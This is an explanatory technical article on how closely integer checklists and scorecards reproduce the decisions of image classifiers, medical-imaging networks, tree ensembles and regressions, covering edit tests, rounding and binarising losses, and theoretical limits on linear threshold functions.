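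Subtracting points helps less than one might hope because the negative groups are not specific to the similar classes. On the three main classes, each negative group counts in between 31% and 97% of all test images. Tredowicz and colleagues suggest that this happens because the classifier decides a photograph is not a beagle when any of the 999 other classes scores higher. The evidence against "beagle" is therefore different for a basset and for a bicycle, and a negative group that covers all the other classes can represent only what they have in common.

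The decision tree used the same areas and did better than either kind of card on the similar classes, perhaps because it can treat the absence of a part as evidence. It did worse than the cards on ordinary images from the random classes, with a balanced fidelity of 97.6%. Whether the tree or the cards appear more faithful therefore depends on which photographs are in the test.

The choice of fitting images may also have contributed. Only about 50 of the 10,000 random fitting images showed one of the five breeds most like a beagle. A card fitted with more images of these breeds might reject more of them, though it might then match fewer of the classifier's acceptances.

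The problem is worst for the classes most similar to the target. When the test included every other dog breed, the flexible surrogate matched 93% of the classifier's rejections. Across the 20 random classes, it did worst where the classifier gave many photographs of similar classes scores close to the target's (a rank correlation of −0.78).

The flexible surrogate accepted 98% of the 21 photographs that the classifier had wrongly called beagles, but much of this agreement may come from accepting hounds in general. About 16 of the 21 photographs show the five similar breeds, and the surrogate also accepted two-thirds of the photographs of those breeds that the classifier rejected.

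### Changing part of an image

Tredowicz and colleagues also tested whether the rules respond to edits the way the classifier does. They took photographs that the classifier accepted and replaced one positive group at a time with the same area of an unrelated image.

| | Beagle | School bus |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | 1,040 | 1,216 |
| Edits that changed the classifier's decision | 84 | 79 |
| Share of those changes that the flexible surrogate followed | 2.4% | 3.8% |
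| Share of those changes that the card followed | 2.4% | 10.1% |

When edits changed the classifier's decision, the beagle cards changed with it in 2 of 84 cases and the school-bus cards in 8 of 79. An overall agreement rate would have hidden this failure, because the classifier usually kept its decision. A rule whose output never changed after an edit would have agreed with the classifier on 92% of the edited beagle photographs.

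The beagle photograph in the earlier table shows why edits so rarely change a card's decision. It has 11 points and needs 6. If an edit removed the top of the head, the item worth the most points on the card, the photograph would still have 6 points and be accepted. Such a surplus is normal, with a median of 6 points for beagles and 7 for school buses.

The surrogate's score was more informative than its decision. The score moved in the same direction as the classifier's in 72% of the beagle edits and 77% of the school-bus edits. Tredowicz and colleagues then fitted the surrogate to the classifier's confidence instead of its yes/no decisions. The refitted surrogate matched 12% of the changed decisions for both classes, but no more of the rejections on similar classes than before.

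Adding parts caused the opposite error. When Tredowicz and colleagues pasted a positive group into an unrelated photograph, the school-bus cards changed their decision 14.1% of the time and the classifier only 0.2% of the time. For beagles, the figures were 2.5% and zero. The cards coped well with ordinary variation. The researchers applied slight noise, brightness changes, image compression and shifts of a few pixels to photographs that the classifier accepted. Whenever the classifier's decision stayed the same, the card's did too.

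Close agreement on natural photographs therefore doesn't show that a card and a classifier rely on the same evidence, but testing both on edited images can reveal any difference.

### Chest X-rays and heart videos

Medical images give a lower but probably more useful estimate of fidelity, because the test sets contain fewer images that are easy to reject. Tredowicz and colleagues fitted checklists to a network that detects fluid around the lungs (effusion) and fluid in the lungs (edema). The network classified 136 of the 413 test X-rays as showing effusion, whereas the image classifier labels roughly one photograph in a thousand as a beagle.

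Each finding has two cards. One counts signs of disease. The other counts areas of normal-looking lung and reports the finding unless there are enough of them.

| Finding | Card counting signs of disease | Card counting normal lung | Flexible surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 93.7% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Edema | 92.0% | 94.5% | 94.9% |

The figures are balanced fidelities. For edema, counting what looks normal matched the network more closely than counting what looks diseased. Fidelity also depends on the network, as the same two kinds of card reached only 84–86% with a second X-ray network.

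The X-ray surrogates matched their network's response to edits much more often than the photograph surrogates did. When removing a positive group changed the network's decision, it also changed the surrogate's in 72% of cases for effusion and 59% for edema, compared with 2–4% for the photographs. This may be because the X-ray network computes a single score for each finding, so evidence for and against the finding affects the same number. But the two experiments used different networks, images and grids, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

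The heart-video experiment used ultrasound recordings of newborns, with three views of each heart. Tredowicz and colleagues took two video networks, trained each in two ways, and fitted cards to two of their decisions: "no defect" and "a defect in all three views". Across these eight combinations, the two-sided cards had balanced fidelities of 83–92% on 209 test samples. The average was 88.8%, compared with 90.3% for the flexible surrogates.

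On another 99 samples, some from a newer source, the cards' average fell to 82.0%. The surrogates fell just as far, to 81.9%, so the cards' simplicity did not cause the drop. When Tredowicz and colleagues altered the coloured overlay that shows blood flow in the videos, the surrogates for one of the four trained networks still agreed with that network on 93–95% of the test samples. For the other three networks, agreement dropped to 53–82%.

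### Rules extracted from tree ensembles

For tabular data, the models most similar to these cards are short sets of rules taken from tree ensembles. Every path through a decision tree is a rule, such as "on a ventilator and with more than eight diagnoses". A tree with six levels of questions has up to 64 complete paths, so an ensemble of 500 such trees can contain 32,000 rules. That is too many for a person to read, but a few of them may account for most of the ensemble's predictions.

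Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, a different team from the one behind FasterRisk, choose those few by optimisation. In simplified form, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(y_i - \sum_{r} w_r\, \mu_r\, \mathbf{1}[\text{case } i \text{ satisfies rule } r]\right)^2 + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_r w_r^2,$$

while allowing at most $K$ rules to have a non-zero weight. Here $y_i$ is the true outcome, measured from the average, $\mu_r$ is the average outcome among the training cases that satisfy rule $r$, and $w_r$ is the weight the method gives that rule. The second term discourages large weights. The method can also shorten a rule by dropping its last conditions.

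They apply it to the length of patients' stays in intensive care and present the result as a ten-line scorecard. For example, having more than 21 distinct diagnoses adds 1.86 days to the prediction, and having seven or fewer subtracts 0.85. The scorecard is not an integer checklist, because the contributions are not whole numbers and some lines combine three conditions. Those combined conditions let the scorecard capture interactions that a list of single-feature items would miss.

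Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko measure accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. On new patients, the ten rules had an $R^2$ of 0.31, compared with 0.32 for the full ensemble of 1,000 trees and 0.21 for a single tree. In a survey of household income, ten rules had an $R^2$ of 0.50 and the ensemble 0.55. Across 25 other datasets, ten rules typically lost about 10% of the ensemble's $R^2$, and 25 rules lost about 5%.

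Those results show that a few rules can replace a large ensemble with a small loss of accuracy. They don't show how closely the rules and the ensemble agree, because Liu and colleagues fitted and tested the rules on true outcomes. The inequality for yes/no decisions has a counterpart for numerical predictions. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, a model's root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$, which is 0.83 for the ten intensive-care rules and 0.82 for the ensemble. The typical gap between the two sets of predictions could therefore be anything from about 0.01 to 1.66 standard deviations. The true gap is probably well below the maximum, since the rules come from the ensemble, but we can't determine how far below from $R^2$.

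Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, did measure agreement. They compared 12 ways of summarising a random forest on 11 kinds of simulated data and 67 real datasets, and scored each summary separately on its match with the forest and its match with the true outcomes. None of the 12 is an integer checklist. (One is called SLIM, but it is a tree with a linear formula in each branch and has nothing to do with Ustun and Rudin's method.)

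The method closest to a checklist is a linear model that adds features one at a time and fits their weights to the forest's predictions. This is select-regress-and-round without the rounding, though Mairhöfer and colleagues used it only to predict quantities. In the simulations where the features' effects simply added up, it was one of the two methods that matched the forest best. Other methods did better when the effects differed between subgroups or followed curves. A weighted sum can therefore describe even a forest of 500 trees comparatively well if the forest has learned roughly additive effects.

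RuleFit, another of the 12, is also close in form, though its weights aren't whole numbers either. *RCProb* (2026) explains that RuleFit turns the leaves of trees into yes/no features and fits a sparse weighted sum to them. Mairhöfer and colleagues found that RuleFit matched the forest best on a problem where the answer depended on a combination of two features, but poorly on two tasks with ten possible answers.

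Taking rules from a forest doesn't guarantee agreement with it. The method inTrees selects rules from the forest's trees but scores them by their errors on the true outcomes, so a rule gets no credit for reproducing one of the forest's mistakes. In the simulations that involved predicting a quantity, inTrees was among the methods that agreed least with the forest.

Mairhöfer and colleagues also included a tree fitted to the true outcomes instead of the forest's predictions. In the three classification simulations, this tree and one fitted to the forest's decisions had the two best average ranks for agreement with the forest. On one of the tasks, the tree fitted to the true outcomes had the highest agreement. For the image cards, the equivalent control would be a card built from the same groups but fitted to ImageNet's labels.

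## Which simplification loses the most: dropping features, binarising or rounding?

Reducing a model to a checklist usually means dropping most of its features, binarising the rest and rounding the weights. Lumadjeng and colleagues removed information from fitted equations one step at a time. Binarising did by far the most damage, and dropping features did almost none. But they split every measurement at its median, and better cut-points would probably have reduced the loss. Researchers disagree about rounding, mostly because they have tested different methods.

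### One equation in five forms

The study starts from an equation that multiplies the features together, each raised to its own power:

$$z(x) = \alpha \prod_j x_j^{\beta_j}.$$

A logistic function turns $z$ into a probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum,

$$\log |z(x)| = \log|\alpha| + \sum_j \beta_j \log x_j,$$

so the exponents $\beta_j$ act as weights on the logs of the features. If $\alpha$ is positive, a positive exponent means that higher values of the feature raise the risk. Lumadjeng and colleagues compared the full equation with four simpler forms of it:

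| Form | Features | Values | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equation | all | measured | exact |
| Pruned equation | a few | measured | exact |
| Directional rule | a few | measured | +1 or −1 |
| Scorecard | a few | yes/no | 1 to 5 points |
| Tally | a few | yes/no | 1 point each |

Pruning an equation keeps the features with the largest exponents, and only as many as it takes to stay within 0.01 of the full equation's performance on a separate set of cases. Dropping the smallest exponents also limits the worst possible change. If $S$ is the set of dropped features, no case's log score can change by more than $L\sum_{j \in S}|\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is the exponent of feature $x_j$ and $L$ is the largest absolute value that $\log x_j$ can have. Every feature is scaled to lie between 0.01 and 10.01, so $L$ is 4.6. Dropping ten features with exponents of 0.01 could then change a log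 score by at most 0.46.

For the scorecard and the tally, they split each measured feature at its median in the training data, and an item applies if the case falls on the riskier side. The scorecard's points are

$$p_j = \max\left\{1,\ \text{round}\!\left(\frac{5|\beta_j|}{\max_k |\beta_k|}\right)\right\}.$$

Unlike select-regress-and-round, this formula gives every item at least 1 point, so rounding can't remove one. The earlier credit scorecard with 5, 3 and 1 points comes from exponents of 1.4 for use of available credit, −0.9 for months employed and −0.4 for age. Rescaling their absolute values so that the largest is 5 gives 5, 3.2 and 1.4, which round to 5, 3 and 1.

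### What each step cost

Lumadjeng and colleagues measured performance with *PR-AUC*, the area under the precision–recall curve. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and *recall* is the share of positive cases that the rule flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

Suppose four patients have scores of 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the first and third missed their appointments. If the clinic works down the list, its precision is 1/1 at the first patient and 2/3 at the third, for an average of 0.83. A random order would score about the share of positive cases, so when positives are rare, a PR-AUC can be low even if the AUC is high.

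The table shows the PR-AUC of each form, with its rank fidelity to the full equation in brackets. The figures are averages over five random splits of the data.

| Task | Positive cases | Full | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 10.1% | 0.886 | 0.885 (0.85) | 0.642 (0.57) | 0.329 (0.21) | 0.300 (0.20) |
| Account fraud | 9.4% | 0.647 | 0.647 (0.85) | 0.639 (0.83) | 0.333 (0.67) | 0.291 (0.66) |
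| Credit default | 22.1% | 0.380 | 0.377 (0.82) | 0.381 (0.74) | 0.303 (0.38) | 0.334 (0.53) |
| Card fraud | 0.17% | 0.677 | 0.675 (0.70) | 0.621 (0.61) | 0.018 (0.26) | 0.017 (0.41) |

Pruning reduced performance by less than 0.01 on every dataset, even though it cut the loan equation from 42 features to about seven. The choice of features doesn't seem to depend on the pruning method. When Lumadjeng and colleagues instead forced the equation to stay short during training, it kept the same features on three datasets and nearly the same ones on the fourth.

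Binarising lowered PR-AUC more than ignoring the sizes of the weights did on all four datasets. Comparing the directional rule with the tally gives the cleanest test of binarising, because both ignore the sizes of the weights and differ only in whether they use measured values or yes/no items. Binarising lowered PR-AUC by 0.34 for loan default, 0.35 for account fraud, 0.05 for credit default and 0.60 for card fraud. Ignoring the sizes of the weights, the step from the pruned equation to the directional rule, lowered it by 0.24 for loan default, 0.05 for card fraud and almost nothing for the other two.

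The study doesn't isolate the effect of rounding, because it has no yes/no version with exact weights. But replacing the scorecard's 1 to 5 points with a tally of one point per item never changed PR-AUC by more than about 0.04, and the tally did better on credit default.

Rank fidelity often fell when performance did not. For credit default, the directional rule performed as well as the full equation, but its rank fidelity was only 0.74. If few scores tie, the rule and the equation put about 13% of pairs of cases in opposite orders.

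PR-AUC depends only on where the positive cases fall among the negative ones, so swapping two negative cases doesn't affect it. Rank fidelity counts every pair, and in the card-fraud data 99.7% of pairs consist of two legitimate transactions. This helps explain how pruning could reduce rank fidelity to 0.70 and leave PR-AUC almost unchanged. An evaluator who mainly cares about the transactions the model flags should measure agreement on those separately.

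For credit default and card fraud, the tally matched the full equation's ranking better than the scorecard did. This may be because the scorecard's points come from exponents fitted to measured values, and Lumadjeng and colleagues didn't refit them after binarising. Suppose two features have the same exponent, but one varies a hundredfold between people and the other by 10%. The first has much more influence on the equation's score, yet both get the same number of points.

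### Why the median cut-points did so much damage

Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed the cut-points to measure what each simplification removes, not to build the best possible scorecard. They tested only equations with a single product, so other starting models might lose more or less.

For card fraud, the median cut-points alone could explain most of the loss. The pruned equation typically had three features. If three median splits are independent, only one transaction in eight falls on the risky side of all three. Even if that group contained every fraud, its precision would be about 1.4% (0.17% divided by 12.5%). The scorecard's PR-AUC was 0.018. Lumadjeng and colleagues point out that the features in this dataset are anonymised mixtures of the original measurements, which may be unsuitable for yes/no items. But a cut-point that singled out the most extreme 1% of transactions, which they didn't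 try, might have worked much better.

The loan data show a different problem. In one of the fitted equations, total interest received has an exponent of 1.92 and total payments have an exponent of −1.77. These nearly cancel, so the equation depends largely on the ratio between the two. A high ratio is a plausible sign of default, because a borrower who stops paying early has repaid little of the original loan. (These figures are known only after the loan has started, so the equation recognises loans that are going wrong and couldn't be used to screen applicants.)

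The matching scorecard gives 5 points for high interest and 5 for low total payments. Suppose the medians are $2,000 of interest and $10,000 of total payments. Two borrowers have each paid $2,000 in total, of which interest was $1,500 for the first and $200 for the second. Both get 5 points from these two items, although interest makes up 75% of the first borrower's payments and only 10% of the second's. An item such as "interest is more than half of all payments" would capture this difference.

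Other studies suggest that binarising can lose much less accuracy. Jung and colleagues built five-feature checklists with three bins per measurement and weights fitted to those bins. These matched logistic regressions that also used the raw values. In *FasterRisk*, Liu and colleagues offered every observed value as a possible cut-point, which turned one set of credit records into 1,917 yes/no features, and the program chose a handful of them. These results use AUC, which is less sensitive than PR-AUC to false positives when outcomes are rare, so they don't contradict the large losses on fraud. They suggest that a builder should choose the cut-points from data and refit the weights afterwards.

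### Predicting how much the order will change

Lumadjeng and colleagues also found a way to predict the directional rule's rank fidelity without testing the rule. Let $\beta$ hold the exponents of the full equation, and let $d$ hold +1 or −1 for each feature the rule keeps and 0 for each one it drops. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the logged features, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. For any two sets of weights $a$ and $b$, the covariance of the resulting scores is $C(a,b) = \sum_{j,k} a_j b_k \Sigma_{jk}$. The correlation between the two log scores is therefore

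$$\rho = \frac{C(\beta, d)}{\sqrt{C(\beta, \beta)\; C(d, d)}}.$$

A classical result then converts the correlation into Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho).$$

In the three-feature credit example, suppose the logged features are uncorrelated and equally spread out. The numerator is 1.4 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.7 and the denominator is √2.93 × √3 = 2.96, so ρ is 0.91 and the predicted rank fidelity is 0.73. If the exponents had sizes of 1.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the predicted rank fidelity would be only 0.44, because the directional rule would give each of two nearly irrelevant features as much weight as the important one.

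The predictions were accurate on three of the four datasets. Over 15 fitted equations, the average error was 0.017 and the largest was 0.039, although the true rank fidelity ranged from 0.25 to 0.83.

On the account-fraud data, predicting rank fidelity (tau) from the correlation (ρ) gave an average error of 0.236. In one instance the correlation was 0.973, which predicts a rank fidelity of 0.85, but the true value was 0.44. The conversion from ρ to tau assumes a smooth distribution in which ties almost never happen, but the main features in this data are small counts, such as how many accounts share an internet address, so many cases have identical scores.

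An invented example shows how ties can cause an error of this size. Suppose 900 of 1,000 accounts share their address with nobody. The simplified score gives all 900 the same value, while the full score separates them by tiny amounts using the weaker features. The two scores agree on the order of every other pair. The correlation can be close to 1 because the differences among the 900 are so small. But 81% of all pairs are tied only in the simplified score, so the formula for rank fidelity gives

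$$\tau_b = \frac{0.19}{\sqrt{(0.19 + 0.81)(0.19)}} = 0.44.$$

This limits the method's use for checklists. The formula for ρ holds for any two weighted sums, so a builder could use it to compare a card's points with the unrounded weights on the same yes/no items. But checklists have few possible totals and therefore many ties, so converting ρ into a rank fidelity would be unreliable.

### The dispute over rounding

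Jung and colleagues found that rounding reduced performance very little. They compared checklists with points from −3 to 3 against unrounded models using the same features. At every size from one to ten features, average AUC over the 21 datasets differed by less than one percentage point. Their rounded cards also matched SLIM's average accuracy of 86%, although SLIM searches whole-number cards directly.

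Ustun and Rudin call rounding a pitfall. They compared RiskSLIM, their own search method, with three ways of simplifying a penalised logistic regression. *Plain rounding* rounds each coefficient to the nearest whole number. *Rescaled rounding* first multiplies the coefficients so that the largest is 5. *Unit weighting* replaces each coefficient with +1 or −1. Each card could have up to five items. The table shows AUC on new cases, with the number of items on the final card in brackets.

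| Task | Plain rounding | Rescaled rounding | Unit weights | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 78.7% (2) | 81.3% (3) | 81.4% (5) | 85.4% (5) |
| Breast cancer | 83.2% (3) | 84.6% (5) | 84.2% (5) | 84.3% (5) |
| Poisonous mushroom | 89.0% (1) | 95.1% (2) | 96.9% (5) | 98.9% (5) |
| Rearrest | 55.5% (1) | 69.2% (5) | 69.8% (5) | 69.9% (5) |
| Spam email | 62.0% (1) | 87.5% (4) | 86.1% (5) | 92.8% (5) |
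| Opening a bank account | 57.4% (0) | 70.0% (3) | 71.5% (3) | 76.0% (5) |

Plain rounding did very badly because it turned every coefficient smaller than 0.5 into zero. On the bank data, this left a card with no items. Select-regress-and-round always rescales the coefficients before rounding, so these failures aren't evidence against it.

Rescaled rounding is closer to what Jung and colleagues did. It averaged 81.3%, compared with 84.6% for RiskSLIM, but most of its cards had fewer items. On the two tasks where both methods used five items, breast cancer and rearrest, their AUCs were within one point of each other.

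The two teams also chose features differently. Jung and colleagues used stepwise selection before fitting the regression, while Ustun and Rudin's baselines used the penalty to remove features. A penalty strong enough to leave only five features also shrinks their coefficients, which makes the model worse even before rounding.

Ustun and Rudin's data on seizures in intensive-care patients help separate these effects. An unrounded regression limited to four features had an AUC of 74.2%. With rescaled rounding it had 76.1%, a difference well within the variation between test sets. RiskSLIM reached 80.1% with four features, even though its card had to meet extra requirements. Rounding can't explain RiskSLIM's lead, since the unrounded regression was no better than the rounded one. The choice of features and the penalty are more likely causes.

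### How rounding can reverse a decision

Liu and colleagues illustrate bad rounding with a set of lasso coefficients, which can also show how rounding changes a decision. The first four are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83 and 0.47. Suppose the first and fourth items apply to Ana, the second and third apply to Ben, and the original rule flags anyone who totals at least 1.8.

| Weights | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Ana | Ben |
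|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 1.45 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.92 | 1.70 |
| Plain rounding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rescaled, M = 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Rescaled, M = 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |

The original rule flags Ana but not Ben. After plain rounding, Ben has the higher total, so any threshold that flags Ana also flags Ben. With $M = 3$ they tie, so no threshold can separate them. With $M = 5$, a threshold of 7 flags Ana but not Ben, as in the original rule.

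Liu and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that FasterRisk's own rounding method can do. If $L(w)$ is the total logistic loss with the original coefficients and $L(w^+)$ is the loss after rounding, then

$$L(w^+) - L(w) \le \sqrt{n \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j} (l_i x_{ij})^2\, u_j(1 - u_j)}.$$

Here $u_j$ is the fractional part of coefficient $j$, and $l_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how sensitive the loss on case $i$ is to a change in its score. The term $u_j(1-u_j)$ is zero when the coefficient is already a whole number and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the coefficient is halfway between two whole numbers.

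Multiplying the coefficients by $m$ before rounding means dividing each $x_{ij}$ by $m$ to keep the predictions the same, which lowers the limit on the added loss. For example, if five coefficients all end in .5, every item applies and every $l_i$ equals 1, the limit without rescaling is 1.12 per case. This is useless, since a model that gives everyone a 50% risk has a loss of only 0.69. A multiplier of 5 lowers the limit to 0.22.

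RiskSLIM has no such multiplier. Each point adds 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a coefficient of 1.45 has to become 1 or 2. RiskSLIM's certificate shows that a card is the best on that scale, but a card on a finer scale may be better. When Liu and colleagues removed the multipliers from FasterRisk, performance fell, particularly on seven of their nine datasets. With the multipliers, FasterRisk beat RiskSLIM in almost every comparison, even when RiskSLIM was allowed an hour per model.

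### Rounding and probabilities

Rescaling can badly distort probabilities even when it leaves the order of cases intact. If a regression gives a patient log-odds of 1, the estimated risk is 73%. Doubling all the coefficients changes the total to 2, which gives a risk of 88% if it is still read as log-odds. In Ustun and Rudin's tests, the gap between predicted and observed risk averaged 18 percentage points for rescaled rounding, compared with 4 for RiskSLIM.

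A builder can avoid most of this error. FasterRisk divides the total by the multiplier before converting it to a risk, and Jung and colleagues look up how often the outcome occurred among past cases with the same total. If rounding has reversed the ranking of two cases, neither correction can restore it. If a surrogate only has to reproduce yes/no decisions, its probabilities don't matter, but the builder should choose a new threshold after rounding.

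A card can also be well calibrated without being informative. Ustun and Rudin's card with no items gave everyone a risk of 11.9%, close to the true rate of 11.3%. It had the lowest calibration error of any method on its training data, but its AUC there was 50%. Lumadjeng and colleagues report that all five of their forms have low calibration error after adjustment, including the card-fraud scorecard, whose PR-AUC was 0.018. With so few frauds, a rule that gave every transaction a risk of 0.17% would also have a low calibration error.

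None of these comparisons measures how many decisions rounding changes. For a short card, a builder can count them by listing every possible set of answers. The clinic's regression has five yes/no items, including the one for Monday appointments, so there are 32 sets. With $M = 3$, the card makes the same decision as the unrounded regression on 30 of them, and the estimated risk in both exceptions is 47.5%, just below the 50% cut-off. With $M = 1$, only the first two items keep any points, and the card matches just 26 sets even with the best threshold. With $M = 10$ and a threshold of 14, the card matches all 32. Fidelity among real patients would depend on how many of them give each set of answers.

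## Which decision rules can no short checklist reproduce?

No checklist can reproduce a rule in which the same item counts towards acceptance in some cases and against it in others. Short checklists also can't reproduce some weighted sums that spread their weight thinly over many items. Better rounding or a longer search can't fix either problem, because the limit comes from the checklist format.

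### Linear threshold functions

A *linear threshold function* is a rule that gives each yes/no item a fixed weight, adds up the weights of the items that apply and accepts if the total reaches a threshold:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases}\text{accept} & \text{if } \sum_j w_j x_j \ge \theta,\\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every checklist over yes/no items is a linear threshold function whose weights are the items' points, which may be negative.

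Conversely, a logistic regression on yes/no items always makes the same decisions as some integer checklist, although the points may be enormous. With $n$ items there are only $2^n$ possible sets of answers, so there is a gap between the lowest accepted total and the highest rejected one. We can therefore round the weights to close enough fractions without changing any decision, then multiply them all by a common denominator to get whole numbers.

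Most possible rules are not linear threshold functions. Two items allow four sets of answers and therefore 16 rules, and 14 of these are linear threshold functions. The exceptions are "exactly one applies" and "both or neither applies". Five items allow about 4.3 billion rules, but only 94,572 of them, or about one in 45,000, are linear threshold functions. Most of the others are arbitrary patterns that no model is likely to learn, so these counts don't measure how often a checklist will fail in practice.

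### Why "exactly one applies" is impossible

Suppose item A is worth $a$ points, item B is worth $b$, and the threshold is $T$. To accept exactly when one of the two applies, the card must meet four conditions:

| Items that apply | Total | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | $0 < T$ |
| Only A | $a$ | $a \ge T$ |
| Only B | $b$ | $b \ge T$ |
| Both | $a + b$ | $a + b < T$ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives $a + b \ge 2T$. Since $T$ is positive, $a + b \ge 2T > T$. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of points works.

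A card can still match the classifier on any three of the four groups, as in the two-feature example from Marx and colleagues, so the best possible fidelity is 75% if the groups are equally common.

A builder who selects features one at a time might not choose A or B. The rule accepts half of the cases in which A applies and half of those in which it doesn't, so A looks useless on its own, and so does B. Each item also looks useless on its own under *parity*, the rule that accepts when an odd number of items apply. With ten items and every combination of answers equally likely, the best checklist agrees with parity on only 62% of cases.

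A rule can also be impossible for a card to reproduce when every item always counts in the same direction. Suppose the clinic's network flags patients for whom A and B both apply, or C and D both apply. A card would need $a + b \ge T$ and $c + d \ge T$, so all four items together would be worth at least $2T$. But it would also have to reject patients with only A and C, or only B and D, so the same four items would have to total less than $2T$. A card with 2 points each for A and B, 1 each for C and D, and a threshold of 4 still gets 15 of the 16 sets of answers right. It misses only patients with C and D but neither A nor B.

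### Adding combined items

The usual fix is to add an item for the combination. A checklist can reproduce "exactly one of A and B applies" by giving 1 point for A, 1 point for B and −2 points for "A and B", with a threshold of 1. The total is 0 if neither applies, 1 if only one applies and 0 if both apply. A single item worded "exactly one of A and B" would also work.

With enough combined items, a checklist can reproduce any rule. In the extreme case, it has one item for each possible set of answers to $n$ yes-or-no questions, which makes it a lookup table with $2^n$ lines. Adding combined items is therefore useful only if a few are enough.

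Those few are hard to find because there are so many candidates. Twenty items have 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. There are 15,504 ways to choose five items from 20, but about 3.2 billion ways to choose five from the 20 items and their 190 pairs. The larger search takes longer, and some combinations will fit a small sample by luck.

Shortcuts for choosing pairs can miss the right one. A builder who pairs only items that have already proved useful alone would never form "A and B" in the example above. Knowledge of the subject is often a better guide. A loan officer, for instance, could suggest using the share of a borrower's payments that went to interest, without testing every pair of columns.

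### When interactions matter

Interactions often reduce fidelity only slightly because the combination the card gets wrong is rare. For "exactly one applies", a builder can choose which of the four groups the card gets wrong, so the best fidelity is 100% minus the share of the smallest group. If A is "under 26" and B is "retired", hardly anyone is both, so a card that accepts when at least one applies will match the rule on almost every patient.

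Many interactions also change the size of an effect without reversing it. Smoking may raise a patient's risk more after 60 than before, but it raises the risk at both ages. A two-item checklist can reproduce the decisions of any model without a reversal, because the only two rules it can't reproduce both involve one. A checklist with more items may fail, as with "A and B, or C and D", but often on only a few sets of answers.

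Interactions dominate when the decision depends on how two facts relate to each other, as it did in the chess endgames. Fraud detection could provide another case. Imagine a shop that sells in two countries, home and abroad, and a model that flags any order whose card and delivery address are from different countries:

| Card | Delivery | Share of orders | Model | Best plain card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
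| home | home | 48% | pass | pass |
| abroad | abroad | 48% | pass | pass |
| abroad | home | 2% | flag | flag |
| home | abroad | 2% | flag | pass |

The plain checklist gives 1 point for a payment card from abroad and −1 for a delivery abroad, and flags orders with at least 1 point. Its fidelity is 98%, but it misses half of the orders that the model flags, so its balanced fidelity is only 75%. An evaluator would also wrongly conclude that the model treats foreign cards as riskier than home cards. A single item, "the countries differ", would fix both problems.

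### Points large enough for exact agreement

If the original model is a linear threshold function, some integer checklist on the same items matches it exactly. Håstad (1994), in *On the size of weights for threshold gates*, gives a proof that the points never need to exceed

$$2^{-n}(n+1)^{(n+1)/2}.$$

| Number of items | Points never need to exceed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 521 |
| 20 | about 73 million |

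Integer points from −3 to 3 are enough to reproduce the decisions of every linear rule on four yes/no items, but some linear rules on five items need a wider range.

The clinic's regression, for example, had coefficients of 1.50, 0.95, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.20, and flagged patients whose total was above 2.0. Rounding with $M = 10$ matched its decisions on all 32 possible sets of answers, but points of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 with a threshold of 6 also match them all. Ordinary rounding with $M = 4$ misses this card because it gives 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1.

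No card that gives each item at most 3 points can match all 32 of the regression's decisions. The regression flags patients with only items 1 and 2 but not those with only items 1 and 4, so item 2 must be worth more than item 4. It flags patients with only items 1 and 3 but not those with only items 2, 3 and 4, so item 1 must be worth more than items 2 and 4 together. Item 4 must be worth at least 1 point, because adding it to items 1 and 5 changes the decision. Item 2 must therefore be worth at least 2 points and item 1 at least 4.

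For long lists the numbers really can become enormous. When $n$ is a power of 2, Håstad constructs a linear threshold function that needs integer weights of around

$$2^{(n \log_2 n)/2 - n},$$

which is close to the upper limit. The precise lower bound includes a correction factor that makes it useless for 32 items, but for 64 items it shows that some weight must be at least $8 \times 10^{16}$. Nobody would add up such a card by hand.

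### Approximate agreement needs much smaller points

If a few disagreements are acceptable, the points can be much smaller. Theorists write $\epsilon$ for the largest share of cases on which the simpler rule may disagree with the original. Most of their results assume that every set of answers is equally likely, as if a fair coin decided each item. An $\epsilon$ of 0.05 then means a fidelity of at least 95% on these random cases.

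Consider a rule that decides whether one ten-digit binary number is at least as large as another. It has 20 yes/no items, one for each digit, and the natural weights double from each digit to the next, up to 512. But the first digits usually settle the matter, so a card can ignore the rest:

| Leading digits compared | Items | Largest points | Fidelity on random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 75.0% |
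| 2 | 4 | 2 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 93.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 98.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 100% |

*Every Linear Threshold Function Has a Low-Weight Approximator* (Servedio, 2007) uses number comparison to introduce the general theorem that every linear threshold function has an approximation with fairly small integer weights. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2018, first presented in 2009) reduces the weights needed for small error $\epsilon$, and *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem and low-weight approximation of halfspaces* (De, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2012) reduces them further.

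| Result | Weights that are always large enough |
|---|---|
| Servedio | $\sqrt{n}\cdot 2^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ |
| Diakonikolas and Servedio | $n^{3/2}\cdot 2^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^{2/3})}$ |
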